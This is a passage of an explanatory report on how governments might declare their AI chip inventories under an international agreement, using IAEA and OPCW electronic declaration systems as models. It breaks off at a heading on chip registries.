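# Electronic and Near-Real-Time Declaration Systems for Keeping Compute Inventories Current

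## What a compute declaration contains and how it goes out of date

In a compute declaration, a government lists the AI chips and data centers under its jurisdiction so that other governments can check whether it is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. ("Compute" means computing power.) No treaty in force requires such declarations, and no state files them. They have been proposed in research papers and draft agreements, based on similar declarations in nuclear and chemical arms control.

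A treaty is not close either. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Governments have since signed weaker agreements. That month, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In November ten states, including the US, the UK, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China, signed a declaration against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Any account of compute declarations therefore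 describes a design, and most evidence on how one would perform has to come from other fields.

### Why proposals count chips

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps open databases of AI hardware. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Operators mount the chips in servers, wire the servers into clusters and house the clusters in data centers, which range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, according to Epoch AI. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that one of the large ones, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene,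 will need more land than 450 soccer fields and as much electricity as the population of Seattle.

Governments that wanted to limit AI would find chips easier to verify than most other things. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Frontier AI requires chips, large clusters are hard to hide, and chips can't be copied the way data or algorithms can. Inspectors can also measure what a chip is able to do. Production is concentrated in a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the world's stock. However, a chip count only limits the range of what a state could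 be doing with its hardware and doesn't show what it is actually doing.

Proposals differ in what they would restrict. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect limits on the form, size, quantity and location of large computing facilities, and on training runs above a set amount of computation. Both kinds of limit need a baseline. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would establish it through self-reporting and physical inspection, then monitor the declared chips. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A forbidden run might be split across several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each, so monitoring may have to cover fairly small facilities, and an inventory error of a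 few thousand chips could matter.

Outsiders cannot yet compile such an inventory themselves. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its data center database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies presumably have better coverage, but nobody outside them can tell how much better.

### What the form would ask for

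A declaration is based on a compute inventory, a record of the chips that a state or operator holds, with their type, number, location and status. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let national inventory data pass to international verifiers, the bodies or states that receive and check declarations. There is no agreed form for a declaration, but the proposals together suggest that each line would give the chips' type, number, site, owner and status, along with the site's power capacity.

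A declared chip count means little unless the declaration also gives the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, and Nvidia's H20, a model for the Chinese market, to about 0.15. A state that declared "100,000 chips" could therefore hold the equivalent of 15,000 H100s or of 230,000. The declaration also needs to define the unit it counts, because the glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reserves "accelerator" for the circuit board that carries the chip, while the industry uses "accelerator" and "chip" interchangeably.

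Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so their records would supply most of the data for declarations. But owners also rent their chips to others. For example, Anthropic uses the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns. An agreement that covers who trains which models would therefore need declarations to list users as well as owners.

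Honest states could report totals that differ by millions of chips, depending on whether they count chips that are not yet running. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at about 16 million if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two. On those assumptions, between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI computing power sold was still in warehouses, in transit or awaiting connection. If a form does not separate chips by status (delivered, installed, operating or retired), each state can choose the count that suits it.

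Power capacity is a rough check on the other columns. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them imply a site of about 140 megawatts. If the declared capacity were 300 megawatts, the verifier would have reason to ask about the difference.

When a government submits such a list under an agreement and takes responsibility for it, the list becomes a state-attested declaration. (This differs from hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or configuration, which no government is responsible for.) Verifiers judge the declaration by two standards from nuclear safeguards, correctness and completeness. It is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything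 it should have. Suppose a state lists 40,000 chips at three sites and inspectors find exactly 40,000 there. The declaration is correct, but if a fourth site holds another 10,000 chips that should have been declared, it is incomplete, and counting chips at the three listed sites won't reveal the omission.

A chip declaration is harder to make complete than to make accurate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of the country's total. A Chinese declaration based on customs entries and official sales records could be entirely accurate in what it lists and still omit the smuggled chips.

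### Electronic, frequent and automatic are different things

People who want to modernize declarations tend to run three changes together.

Uploading an annual return to a secure portal saves a state the time that paper, couriers and retyping take. The software can also reject a form with an empty field, but the return still describes the state's compute on only one date in the year.

A periodic declaration is due on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. Near-real-time reporting means reporting at intervals of hours to weeks, short enough for the verifier to act on a change before the next periodic declaration would have arrived. Neither requires automation, since a clerk can fill in a weekly form and an official can sign it.

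In continuous reporting, an instrument or a computer system sends its measurements, or telemetry, without a person preparing each return. A power meter could do this, and so could software that reads the serial number of every chip in a cluster. The more important effect is on responsibility for false reports. An official who knowingly signs a false return has lied on behalf of a state, but a false meter reading may come from tampering or from a worn-out sensor, so the agreement has to settle in advance how to treat each.

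Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, a state could read its meters once a year, or type in its totals every evening. The first compute declarations would probably rely on people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware, and suggests starting with self-reporting, tamper-resistant audit trails or both.

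### How old the number gets

Reporting lag is the time between a change in the inventory and its appearance in the record that the verifier holds. For a growing stock its effect is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of chips on the date that the return describes, and g the monthly net growth, meaning additions minus retirements and departures as a fraction of the stock. After L months the true stock is N × (1 + g)^L, so it exceeds the declared one by

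(1 + g)^L − 1.

The maximum value of L is the reporting interval plus the filing delay, because each return remains the latest one until the next arrives. Suppose a state files at the end of each March, describing its holdings as of the previous December 31. The figure is three months old when filed and 15 months old when the next return replaces it.

For illustration, if a state declares 100,000 chips and its stock grows by a net 3% a month, it already holds about 109,300 chips on the day the return arrives. Just before the next return, it holds about 155,800 without having broken any rule. That is 56% more than the verifier has on record (equivalently, the record is 36% below the true count). The 55,800 unrecorded chips would fill eleven sites of the 5,000-chip size that worries Scher and Thiergart.

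A monthly return filed two weeks after the end of the month is at most a month and a half old, and the gap shrinks to 4.5%, or about 4,500 chips. A daily feed that takes one more day to process leaves a gap of about 200 chips. On these assumptions, moving from annual to monthly returns removes more than 90% of the error, and staff can prepare monthly returns using spreadsheets. The case for a daily feed therefore rests largely on other benefits, such as noticing quickly that chips have moved.

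For the world as a whole, 3% a month is far too low. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the global stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, which works out at 9.6% a month. Its more recent comparison of computing capacity with inference capacity, from November 2026, gives growth of 2.6 times in a year, or about 8.3% a month. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year and doubling every nine months, but that rate describes new sales, while g in the formula refers to the stock. Epoch AI also sees some signs that sales growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

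Chip counts rise more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. Epoch AI's quarterly shipment figures add up to about 9.2 million chips by September 2024 and 19.3 million a year later, which is growth of 6.4% a month. The table applies the formula to each rate, with the same filing delays as before.

| Monthly net growth | Annual return, 15 months old | Monthly return, 1.5 months old | Daily feed, 2 days old |
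|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (illustration) | 56% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 6.4% (chips shipped worldwide, to September 2025) | 154% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 9.6% (world computing power, 2025) | 295% | 15% | 0.6% |

*Excess of the true stock over the declared one, just before the next return arrives.*

At the 2025 rate, by the time the next annual return was due, the last one would show about a quarter of the computing power that existed. These percentages are only illustrations. Epoch AI infers sales from company revenue and media reports, with error margins of about 1.5 times in either direction for most chips, and it does not subtract retired chips, though it thinks they make little difference. A world average is also a poor guide to any one signatory's growth. Computing power may grow more slowly in a state under export controls, and an agreement that capped new chips would lower g by design.

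Real inventories also grow in jumps, which the smooth formula does not capture. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites lists Colossus 1 with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 200,000 on February 17, 2025. A year-end return due in March would have reached the verifier after the doubling but omitted it.

The columns of a declaration also go out of date at different speeds. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a yearly list of large sites might work well enough. Operators can install chips much faster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Location data can become inaccurate even when no chips are added. If an operator moves 10,000 chips from one declared site to another, the national total stays correct, but the declaration's lines for both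 sites are now wrong.

Shortening the lag takes more than a faster form. Each figure needs a source, such as a purchase ledger, a power meter or a chip registry (a database that tracks each chip from sale to retirement), and a person or device to file it. The verifier then has to reconcile the figure with other records and with physical counts, and needs rules for when a feed stops or a value is missing. The declaring state will want to protect its commercial and military secrets, and the verifier will want protection against a doctored feed. Finally, the declaration's legal standing determines whether a government must answer for a number that no official signed.

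## How states file nuclear declarations electronically with the IAEA

The closest working model for compute declarations is the reporting that governments owe to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency applies safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Since 1999 it has moved much of the filing from paper to software while the reporting duties have stayed much the same, so its experience is a fair test of what electronic filing can do on its own.

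### Two streams of declarations

The older stream is nuclear material accounting. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government must list all nuclear material and facilities in the country, along with the facilities' design information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. It then reports changes to the inventory. In 2015 the IAEA received more than 780,000 lines of inventory changes, according to its annual report to member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2016).

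The second stream comes from the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. Its declarations cover activities that could support a weapons program even where no nuclear material is present. A fact sheet by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, NNSA (2020), lists several subjects, including fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of certain equipment, uranium mines and every building on a nuclear site. States filed more than 2,100 of these declarations in 2015.

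For compute, the first stream would be a count of chips, and the second would be a list of chip factories, data centers under construction and imports of specialized equipment. The list helps a verifier check that declarations are complete. For example, if a state imported cooling equipment for three data centers but declared only two, the verifier can ask why.

### What paper cost

The first Additional Protocol declaration reached Vienna by post in March 1998. *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* (Murray, Mock and colleagues, 2021) reports that states have also used fax, hand delivery, microfilm, cassettes, Zip disks, CD-ROMs, USB sticks and email. With many of these channels, a document went through several people before it reached the right one. Officials did not always know which channel was fastest or which of the IAEA's many email addresses to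 use, and when someone left and their inbox was closed, knowledge of past exchanges could be lost.

Staff then had to get each declaration's contents into the agency's databases. When the IAEA (2017) announced a portal that would replace much of this work, it conceded that the process was "normally quite lengthy and labour intensive", with further rounds of questions to the state afterwards. Electronic files were easier to load but not uniform. *The IAEA Additional Protocol Information System* (Augustenborg and Danielson, 2003) explained that states could use their own software or send hard copy, and that the structure of declarations varied between states and even within one state over time.

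Retyping also introduced errors. The agency has acknowledged the problem, but there appears to be no published count of the errors or of the staff hours spent retyping.

### Preparing a declaration in Protocol Reporter

Protocol Reporter is a free desktop program that the IAEA gives to states for preparing Additional Protocol declarations. It does not handle the accounting reports, which have their own forms. The agency released version 1 in 1999 and version 2 in December 2008, according to *Protocol Reporter Update* (Rialhe, Therios and Idinger, 2014). By 2014 version 2 was having problems on 64-bit operating systems, and the US Department of Energy was helping to design a replacement.

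Version 3 of Protocol Reporter dates from 2016. The IAEA's 2017 edition of *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* records that the agency told states in September 2016 that the software was available, and that around a dozen had filed with it by mid-2017. The IAEA's *Protocol Reporter 3* (2022) gives the date as May 2022, but it is a web page for a 30-minute training course, and the date almost certainly refers to the course.

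Braden, Cain and colleagues (2015) describe the design of version 3 in *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Design Specification (SDS)*, though the finished program may differ in detail. If a company starts making parts for uranium centrifuges, for example, an engineer there creates an entry, which is the record of a single activity or location. A guided questionnaire asks what kind of activity it is, what period the entry covers, whether the state has reported the activity before and whether it will continue. The engineer can answer from knowledge of the factory, without knowing the treaty, and the program uses the answers to label the entry as new information, an update or no change. It can also mark the entry as final, so that the IAEA does not expect another one next year.

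The entry then goes to the national authority, the government office responsible for safeguards. Its staff review the entries from every contributor and send back the ones that need work. They group the approved entries into declarations, one for each article of the protocol, and the declarations into a submission. If the state has no activity under an article, it still files a declaration marked "nothing to declare". A compute agreement could usefully copy this rule. If a state left the field for unfinished data centers blank, it might have none, or an official might have skipped the question. Requiring an explicit zero would make the government accountable for the answer.

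Next, the program validates the submission. If required information is missing or invalid, the program reports an error and blocks export to the IAEA until someone fixes it. If something looks wrong but may be intentional, such as a reference to an earlier entry that the program can't find, it gives a warning, and the authority may export anyway. The design includes separate checks for China, France, India, Russia and the United Kingdom, which have their own versions of the protocol, so one program can serve states with different obligations.

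The program produces a single file in XML or JSON, text formats that other software can read. It leaves out internal comments, so the file contains only what the state must declare. The program works without an internet connection, so a cautious government can prepare its declaration on an isolated computer. A year later, the program can turn each continuing entry into a draft update, which makes it harder to omit a site by accident.

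More than ten EU states have delegated parts of their declarations to the European Commission. *Extending Protocol Reporter 3 into a universal AP reporting tool*, a 2018 conference paper, covers changes to the software to fit that arrangement.

Validation can only check entries that exist. If nobody tells the centrifuge company about the protocol, the company creates no entry and the program finds no error. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, describe finding declarable activities as one of a country's most daunting tasks. They write that a state may account carefully for the fuel in its research reactor but not know about a university laboratory that studies the fuel cycle. They advise authorities to search company websites, news and journals, then answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each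 find to determine whether the state must declare it. A government would have the same difficulty finding AI chips outside the big cloud companies, for example in a university cluster or at a trading firm.

### Sending it through the State Declarations Portal

In May 2017 the IAEA launched the State Declarations Portal, a website through which governments can send it both streams of declarations. Use is voluntary. Staff of permanent missions to the agency and the people responsible for safeguards information in each country can register. According to the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)* page, they do so by opening an account on Nucleus, the agency's general login service, and then emailing the portal's contact point.

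According to Murray and colleagues, each user logs in with a personal PIN and a one-time password from a hardware token, which generates a new password every 60 seconds. A stolen token is useless without the PIN. Before uploading a file, the user encrypts it with the IAEA's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt files. Only the matching private key, which the agency keeps, can decrypt them. The portal rejects unencrypted files, and staff decrypt files only inside the safeguards department's internal network, so an intruder who broke into the public website would find only encrypted files.

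The user also signs each file with their own private key. After decrypting the file, the IAEA checks the signature to confirm who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but this check can't establish whether the declaration is true. The signature also makes it hard for the sender to disown the declaration later, which would matter between rivals.

The portal sorts submissions by type, including accounting reports, Additional Protocol declarations and the questionnaires in which states describe the design of their facilities. The IAEA's 2025 edition of *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* reports that the agency added more types in 2024, so that a state can answer a particular IAEA letter under that letter's own subject, and has since made the routing of incoming items more flexible. The agency also sends states acknowledgement letters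 and requests through the portal, along with summaries of the reports it has received, which a state can compare with its own records.

The state and the IAEA can both search a log of these exchanges. They can use it to settle disagreements about whether a return arrived on time, and new officials can read what their predecessors sent. The log proved useful enough inside the agency that the portal has replaced its older system for tracking correspondence, according to the 2024 edition of the same IAEA report. Facility operators can also use the portal, with each operator's access kept separate from the others'.

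### Uptake, and the missing evidence on results

By mid-2021, four years after the launch, 94 member states were using the portal. By the end of June 2025, 127 states had joined, about two thirds of the 191 with safeguards agreements in force. The European Commission had also joined, as had ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material.

Joining is a weak measure of use, however. Murray and colleagues count 3,551 submissions through the portal from its launch to mid-2021, whereas the IAEA registered 23,682 official communications from member states in 2020 alone. The two figures may not count the same things (one submission can carry several files, for example), but most correspondence evidently still went by other routes. The agency has reported steady growth since then, but states still send hard copies, and its 2025 report describes introducing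 document-processing software to help staff extract data from them.

A compute agreement could use electronic filing from the start, since it would have no long-standing paper system to replace and operators already keep digital records. It would still need a backup filing method for states that distrust the portal or lose access to it.

It is hard to say whether these systems made declarations more accurate or more punctual. The IAEA reports that the portal saves time and reduces manual entry and transcription errors, which is plausible because files that load automatically don't have to be retyped. Idinger, Shcherbinin and Mandl, in *Impact of PR3 on the Quality and Consistency of AP Data*, use examples to argue that version 3 of Protocol Reporter improved quality and consistency. But there appear to be no published figures for error rates or late filings before and after either system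 was introduced. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because early adopters' declarations were probably already in good order. The designers of a compute portal could avoid this gap by recording how late each declaration was and how many corrections it needed, starting with the first.

### What electronic filing leaves unchanged

The portal did not change the reporting deadlines. Under the Additional Protocol, according to Kovacic and colleagues, a state must submit a first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, an update by May 15 each year, and quarterly reports on exports of listed equipment. If an update describes the position on December 31, its information is four and a half months old on the due date and sixteen and a half months old when the next update is due.

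If a chip inventory grew at the illustrative 3% a month, the true stock would by then exceed the declared one by 63%, or by 65% if mail and retyping added another two weeks. Electronic filing would therefore remove about two percentage points of the error, and removing most of the rest would require changing the treaty's timetable. The annual timetable suits nuclear sites, which change slowly, much better than it would suit chips.

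Contributors may draft the entries and software may check them, but the national authority decides what goes into the submission and files it on the government's behalf. Some governments may withhold certain information. The US protocol adds to the standard text a provision for excluding information of national security significance, and the United States commits only to declaring its civilian activities. Military data centers would raise the same issue in a compute agreement.

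Finally, the IAEA compares what states file with inspectors' measurements, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and readings from its own remotely monitored instruments, and it checks whether the material balances add up. Electronic records make part of this faster. Since 2024 inspectors have had a tool that imports a facility operator's ledger and compares it with the state's report, even when the operator changes the ledger's format. A compute verifier could similarly compare a cloud company's asset register with the declaration, though this would not detect a building missing from both.

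Software cannot make up for a missing legal duty to report. In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force and so owed no declarations under one. Another group of 13 states still had an old exemption for countries with little nuclear material, which suspends both their duty to submit an initial inventory report and the agency's right to verify. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about these 13 states.

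A state that has a duty to report may also stop complying with it. After the attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran continued to admit inspectors to the undamaged sites, but the Director General told the Board in March 2026 that Iran had not provided the reports or access its agreement required (IAEA, 2026). The agency had warned Iran in January that, without declarations, reports and access for the affected facilities, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied on February 2 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to another IAEA (2026) report.

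## How states file chemical declarations electronically with the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. The convention covers ordinary chemical plants, most of them private, so governments have to get data from companies before they can file declarations. A government declaring AI chips would be in much the same position. The OPCW has run an encrypted filing channel since 2014, three years before the IAEA launched its portal, and regularly publishes figures on how many states use the channel.

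### What a chemical declaration contains

The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons such as sarin, and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. States declare the plant sites that handle these chemicals, along with national totals for production and trade. They also update a list of other chemical production facilities, which make organic chemicals outside the schedules.

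The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out the timetable. States must declare the past year's activities by March 31. They must also declare planned Schedule 1 production at least 90 days before the year begins, and expected activities at Schedule 2 and 3 sites at least 60 days before. The OPCW can later compare these forecasts with what happened. A compute agreement could likewise require forecasts of chip installations. The verifier would then learn about a new site before it was running, which it couldn't do from reports on past activity, however frequent.

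Many states file late. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 83 states with something to declare for 2024 had filed by May 31, 2025, and 69 of them (83%) were on time. By the following March, 90 such states had filed, which lowers the on-time share to 77%. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by one day, and Kuwait missed it by almost a year.

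Unlike the IAEA's system, the convention lets states with nothing to declare file nothing, although some still report that they have nothing to declare. In 2025 OPCW staff therefore had to write to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but filed nothing for 2024, to ask whether those activities were still declarable.

### From the plant to the government: the British form

In the United Kingdom, a government office called the UK National Authority gathers the data from companies, universities and other bodies and declares it to the OPCW. Its guide to the online form, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes the process from the company's side.

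Before each round, the authority emails the main contact at every site with the deadline. It also notifies the person responsible for the legal side, usually the company secretary or someone of similar rank. The main contact logs in and finds a form for each site. If the organization has declared before, the form already contains the details of the site and its plants, as well as last year's list of suppliers and customers. This saves a lot of typing, because the list can run to 100 companies or more. The contact then enters the chemicals, updates the list and can pass the draft to a colleague, and the authority can't see any of it until the company submits the form.

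The software checks that the company has filled in every mandatory field and that the chemical quantities add up, and it blocks submission until the errors are corrected. This is the best time to catch a typing error, because the person filling in the form has the plant's records to hand. If the error reached the OPCW, it would have to query the company through the government. The person submitting the form states their position in the company and ticks a box marked "I agree" under a formal statement. The national authority then reviews the form and may send it back for changes. Software for compute declarations could run similar checks, such as comparing a site's chip count with its power capacity.

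Pre-filling is risky because a busy user can approve last year's data without reading it. Another British guide, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), covers sites that make discrete organic chemicals. Their form pre-fills even the answers that determine whether the site must declare, though the user can amend them. If a plant changed its process and nobody updated those answers, the form could pass every check and still be wrong. A compute form would be safer if it pre-filled addresses and owners but left the chip counts blank, because last year's counts will almost certainly be out of date.

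The authority combines the sites' forms into the national declaration. The OPCW recorded the British declaration for 2024 on March 18, 2025, 13 days early. Inspectors may later visit a declared site, mainly to check that its declaration is accurate, according to British guidance for inspected companies (UK government, 2016).

### EDNA, its replacement and the common file format

The OPCW released the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities (EDNA), a free program for preparing national declarations, in November 2008 (OPCW, *New Version of the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities*, 2009).

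According to a 2012 OPCW flyer, a national authority used EDNA to keep a list of its facilities and select the ones it had to declare each year. EDNA stored their details for reuse and warned the user about inconsistent data or missing items that the convention required. It could also add up the figures for Schedule 2 and 3 sites into national totals, which prevents arithmetic errors.

EDNA produced an XML file, as Protocol Reporter can. A state new to the program could ask the OPCW for its own recent declaration in XML and import it, which filled the database with details of all its plant sites. States that preferred their own software could use EDNA to check that their files met the OPCW's specification and to convert between XML and a second accepted format.

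The OPCW modernized the file format of declarations before the means of delivery. It counts a declaration as electronic only if it includes XML files, so a scanned form does not qualify however the state sends it, but an XML file on a disc does. In 2012, officials were still copying EDNA's output onto a CD and sending it to the OPCW through their country's permanent representative.

EDNA is now obsolete. Its last version dates from January 2018, and in February 2020 the OPCW released a web application to replace it, the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS), according to the OPCW's *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2020). Unlike EDNA, EDIS lets companies enter data and pass it to their national authority. The OPCW stopped EDNA training in 2020, according to its *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2021), and its website now lists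 only EDIS among its declaration resources.

States switched slowly from EDNA to EDIS. In the 2020 round, 38 used EDNA and 4 used EDIS. By 2022, 24 states used each and another five used their own software, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2022). *EDNA*, an undated page by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, still gives EDNA as the authority's filing method. A compute verifier should therefore expect files from several generations of software at once, which is manageable if all the software produces the same format.

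The software also must be updated when the treaty's definitions change. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), the member states changed the schedules for the first time in 2019, adding several chemicals to Schedule 1. EDIS users could not declare the new chemicals until an update in September 2020. Since chip designers release new models every year or so, a compute form would need a list of chip types that the verifier could extend without issuing new software.

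The OPCW's *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2021) reports that 54 of 81 declarations (67%) were at least partly electronic that year, and that these covered 95% of all declared plant sites and facilities. Evidently, the states that don't file electronically have small chemical industries. Ownership of AI chips is also very concentrated, so a common format would cover most of the world's stock even if only a few governments adopted it.

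Schedule 1 facilities lagged behind, with only 18 of 29 declared electronically. Governments may have wanted to keep their most sensitive sites out of shared software. They may also have kept their old filing method out of habit, because the version of EDNA described in the 2012 flyer did not handle Schedule 1 facilities. If sensitivity is the reason, military data centers would probably also be the last to appear in a compute declaration system.

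Some governments send an electronic declaration and then a paper copy that they call the "authoritative" version. OPCW staff have to check one against the other, which uses up part of the time the electronic file saved. A compute agreement could avoid this by specifying which version is authoritative.

### The Secure Information Exchange

Until 2014, a state could send the OPCW classified information only by hand. The national authority usually sent it by diplomatic pouch to the country's representatives, who delivered it in person. The OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) notes that late filers often blamed this journey for the delay, and that some states sent confidential information by ordinary post or email, which the rules did not allow. OPCW staff began work on SIX as an alternative in 2012, tested it with several states in 2013, and launched it in July 2014. Gulay and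 Milenkovic (2014) presented it at an IAEA symposium shortly afterwards in *The Secure Information Exchange (SIX) Project at the OPCW*.

The Secure Information Exchange system (SIX) transfers files, and the sender decides what they contain. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) sets out the current terms. A government may register up to four people (the limit was two in 2014), and each laboratory that analyzes samples for the OPCW may register two. Every user creates a pair of cryptographic keys and sends the OPCW the fingerprint of the public key, a short code that identifies it. To file a declaration, the user logs in with a password and a second authentication code, then uploads a file they have signed and encrypted.

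The user gets a notice when the upload succeeds and another when the OPCW downloads the file. After decrypting it, OPCW staff send a confirmation, with a copy to the country's permanent representative. A paper copy is required only if there is an operational need.

The legal filing date is the date of the first successful transmission. Under the 2014 terms, a state would also not breach its deadline if a fault in SIX had stopped the file from getting through. The 2025 terms, which replaced them, omit this protection. A compute agreement should include it, or an outage on the last day could put honest states in violation.

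States can send documents through SIX at any level of classification, from unclassified to "OPCW Highly Protected". Under the 2014 terms, each state chose the highest level it would accept through SIX, and if it chose none, the OPCW sent it only unclassified material. Since 2025, registration has covered all levels for both sending and receiving.

This has made SIX more useful for sending information from the OPCW back to states. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), in 2025 the OPCW used SIX to send discrepancy notes to 44 states, redacted declarations to 35 and its annual verification report to two. The OPCW sends a discrepancy note when an exporting and an importing state declare different figures for the same trade. Twice a year it sends redacted declarations, which let governments read part of what others have declared.

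Rivals in a compute agreement would need to exchange both declarations and follow-up questions with the verifier. Suppose one state declared exports of 50,000 accelerators to another, which declared imports of 40,000. The verifier would have to question both states, and its questions would contain confidential trade data, so they would need as much protection as the declarations.

### Why many declarations still arrive by other routes

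The OPCW's updates show that use of SIX has grown slowly. The 2021 figures come from its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2021).

| Date | States registered | Active users | Annual declarations of past activities received through SIX | Documents received since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2021 | 61 | 107 | 38 (about half) | 1,539 |
| April 30, 2025 | 67 | 124 | 40 of 77 (51.9%) | 2,338 |
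| April 21, 2026 | 69 | 137 | 42 of 72 (58.3%) | 2,588 |

The number of declarations filed through SIX rose by only four in almost five years. More than half of the latest increase in SIX's share came from a fall in the total number of declarations, from 77 to 72. If the total had stayed at 77, the 42 filed through SIX would have been 54.5%. The shares are probably also too high, because the total of 72 matches the number received by the March 31 deadline, which suggests that it leaves out late declarations. According to OPCW figures, 93 states had filed for 2024 by the end of May 2025, 43 of them (46%) through SIX.

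The OPCW's documents support three reasons why SIX is only partly used. First, it is optional, and a registered state can return to hand delivery at any time. At least 27 registered states had not filed through SIX by April 21, 2026, though some of them may have been late or had nothing to declare. Second, some governments still treat paper as the authoritative version. Third, users have had problems, mostly with their accounts. In 2022 the OPCW reported that these problems peaked around the filing deadlines, and it planned to check accounts before each round.

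Other explanations are inference. National secrecy rules might stop some states from sending declarations electronically, but the old OPCW limits on classified information did not, because they applied to what states received. Lack of staff is also plausible, since the OPCW says that some states have difficulty identifying declarable activities and collecting the data. However, states must do that work before choosing a delivery method, so the difficulty would delay a paper declaration just as much.

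It is harder to judge how much distrust discourages states from using SIX. The attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018 gave governments a reason for caution, and so do the terms of use, which let the OPCW change or withdraw the service at any time and accept no liability for losses. Yet about 86% of the documents that states have sent through SIX are classified, so the governments that use it evidently trust it with secrets. For many of the others, the simplest explanation may be that they file one short declaration a year and have an embassy nearby. The pandemic made hand delivery harder, but the number of registered states rose only from 59 at the end of 2019 to 61 at the end of 2021, although those already registered used the system more.

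A compute agreement would therefore need a paper route, at least for states that would otherwise refuse to join. The paper form should have the same fields as the electronic one, so that the verifier can enter it in the common format and ask the state to confirm the result. Data filed on paper could still end up on the network. Under the 2025 terms, SIX users can receive classified documents containing information from states that have never registered, so a government that avoids SIX protects its declaration only on the way to The Hague. A state that insisted on paper for security reasons would want a say in how the verifier stored and shared its data afterwards. Paper also limits how often a state can report, since a courier could deliver monthly returns but could not keep up daily ones for long.

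## Chip registries and location checks as a source of inventory data

A government that had to report its AI chips every month would need a record that stayed current between filings. A chip registry, which follows each chip from manufacture to scrap, could supply one. No treaty registry exists, so the design for one has to come from proposals and ordinary stock-keeping. Location checks and vendor tools are further developed, because the United States wants to use them to enforce its export controls on China.

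### How the ledger works

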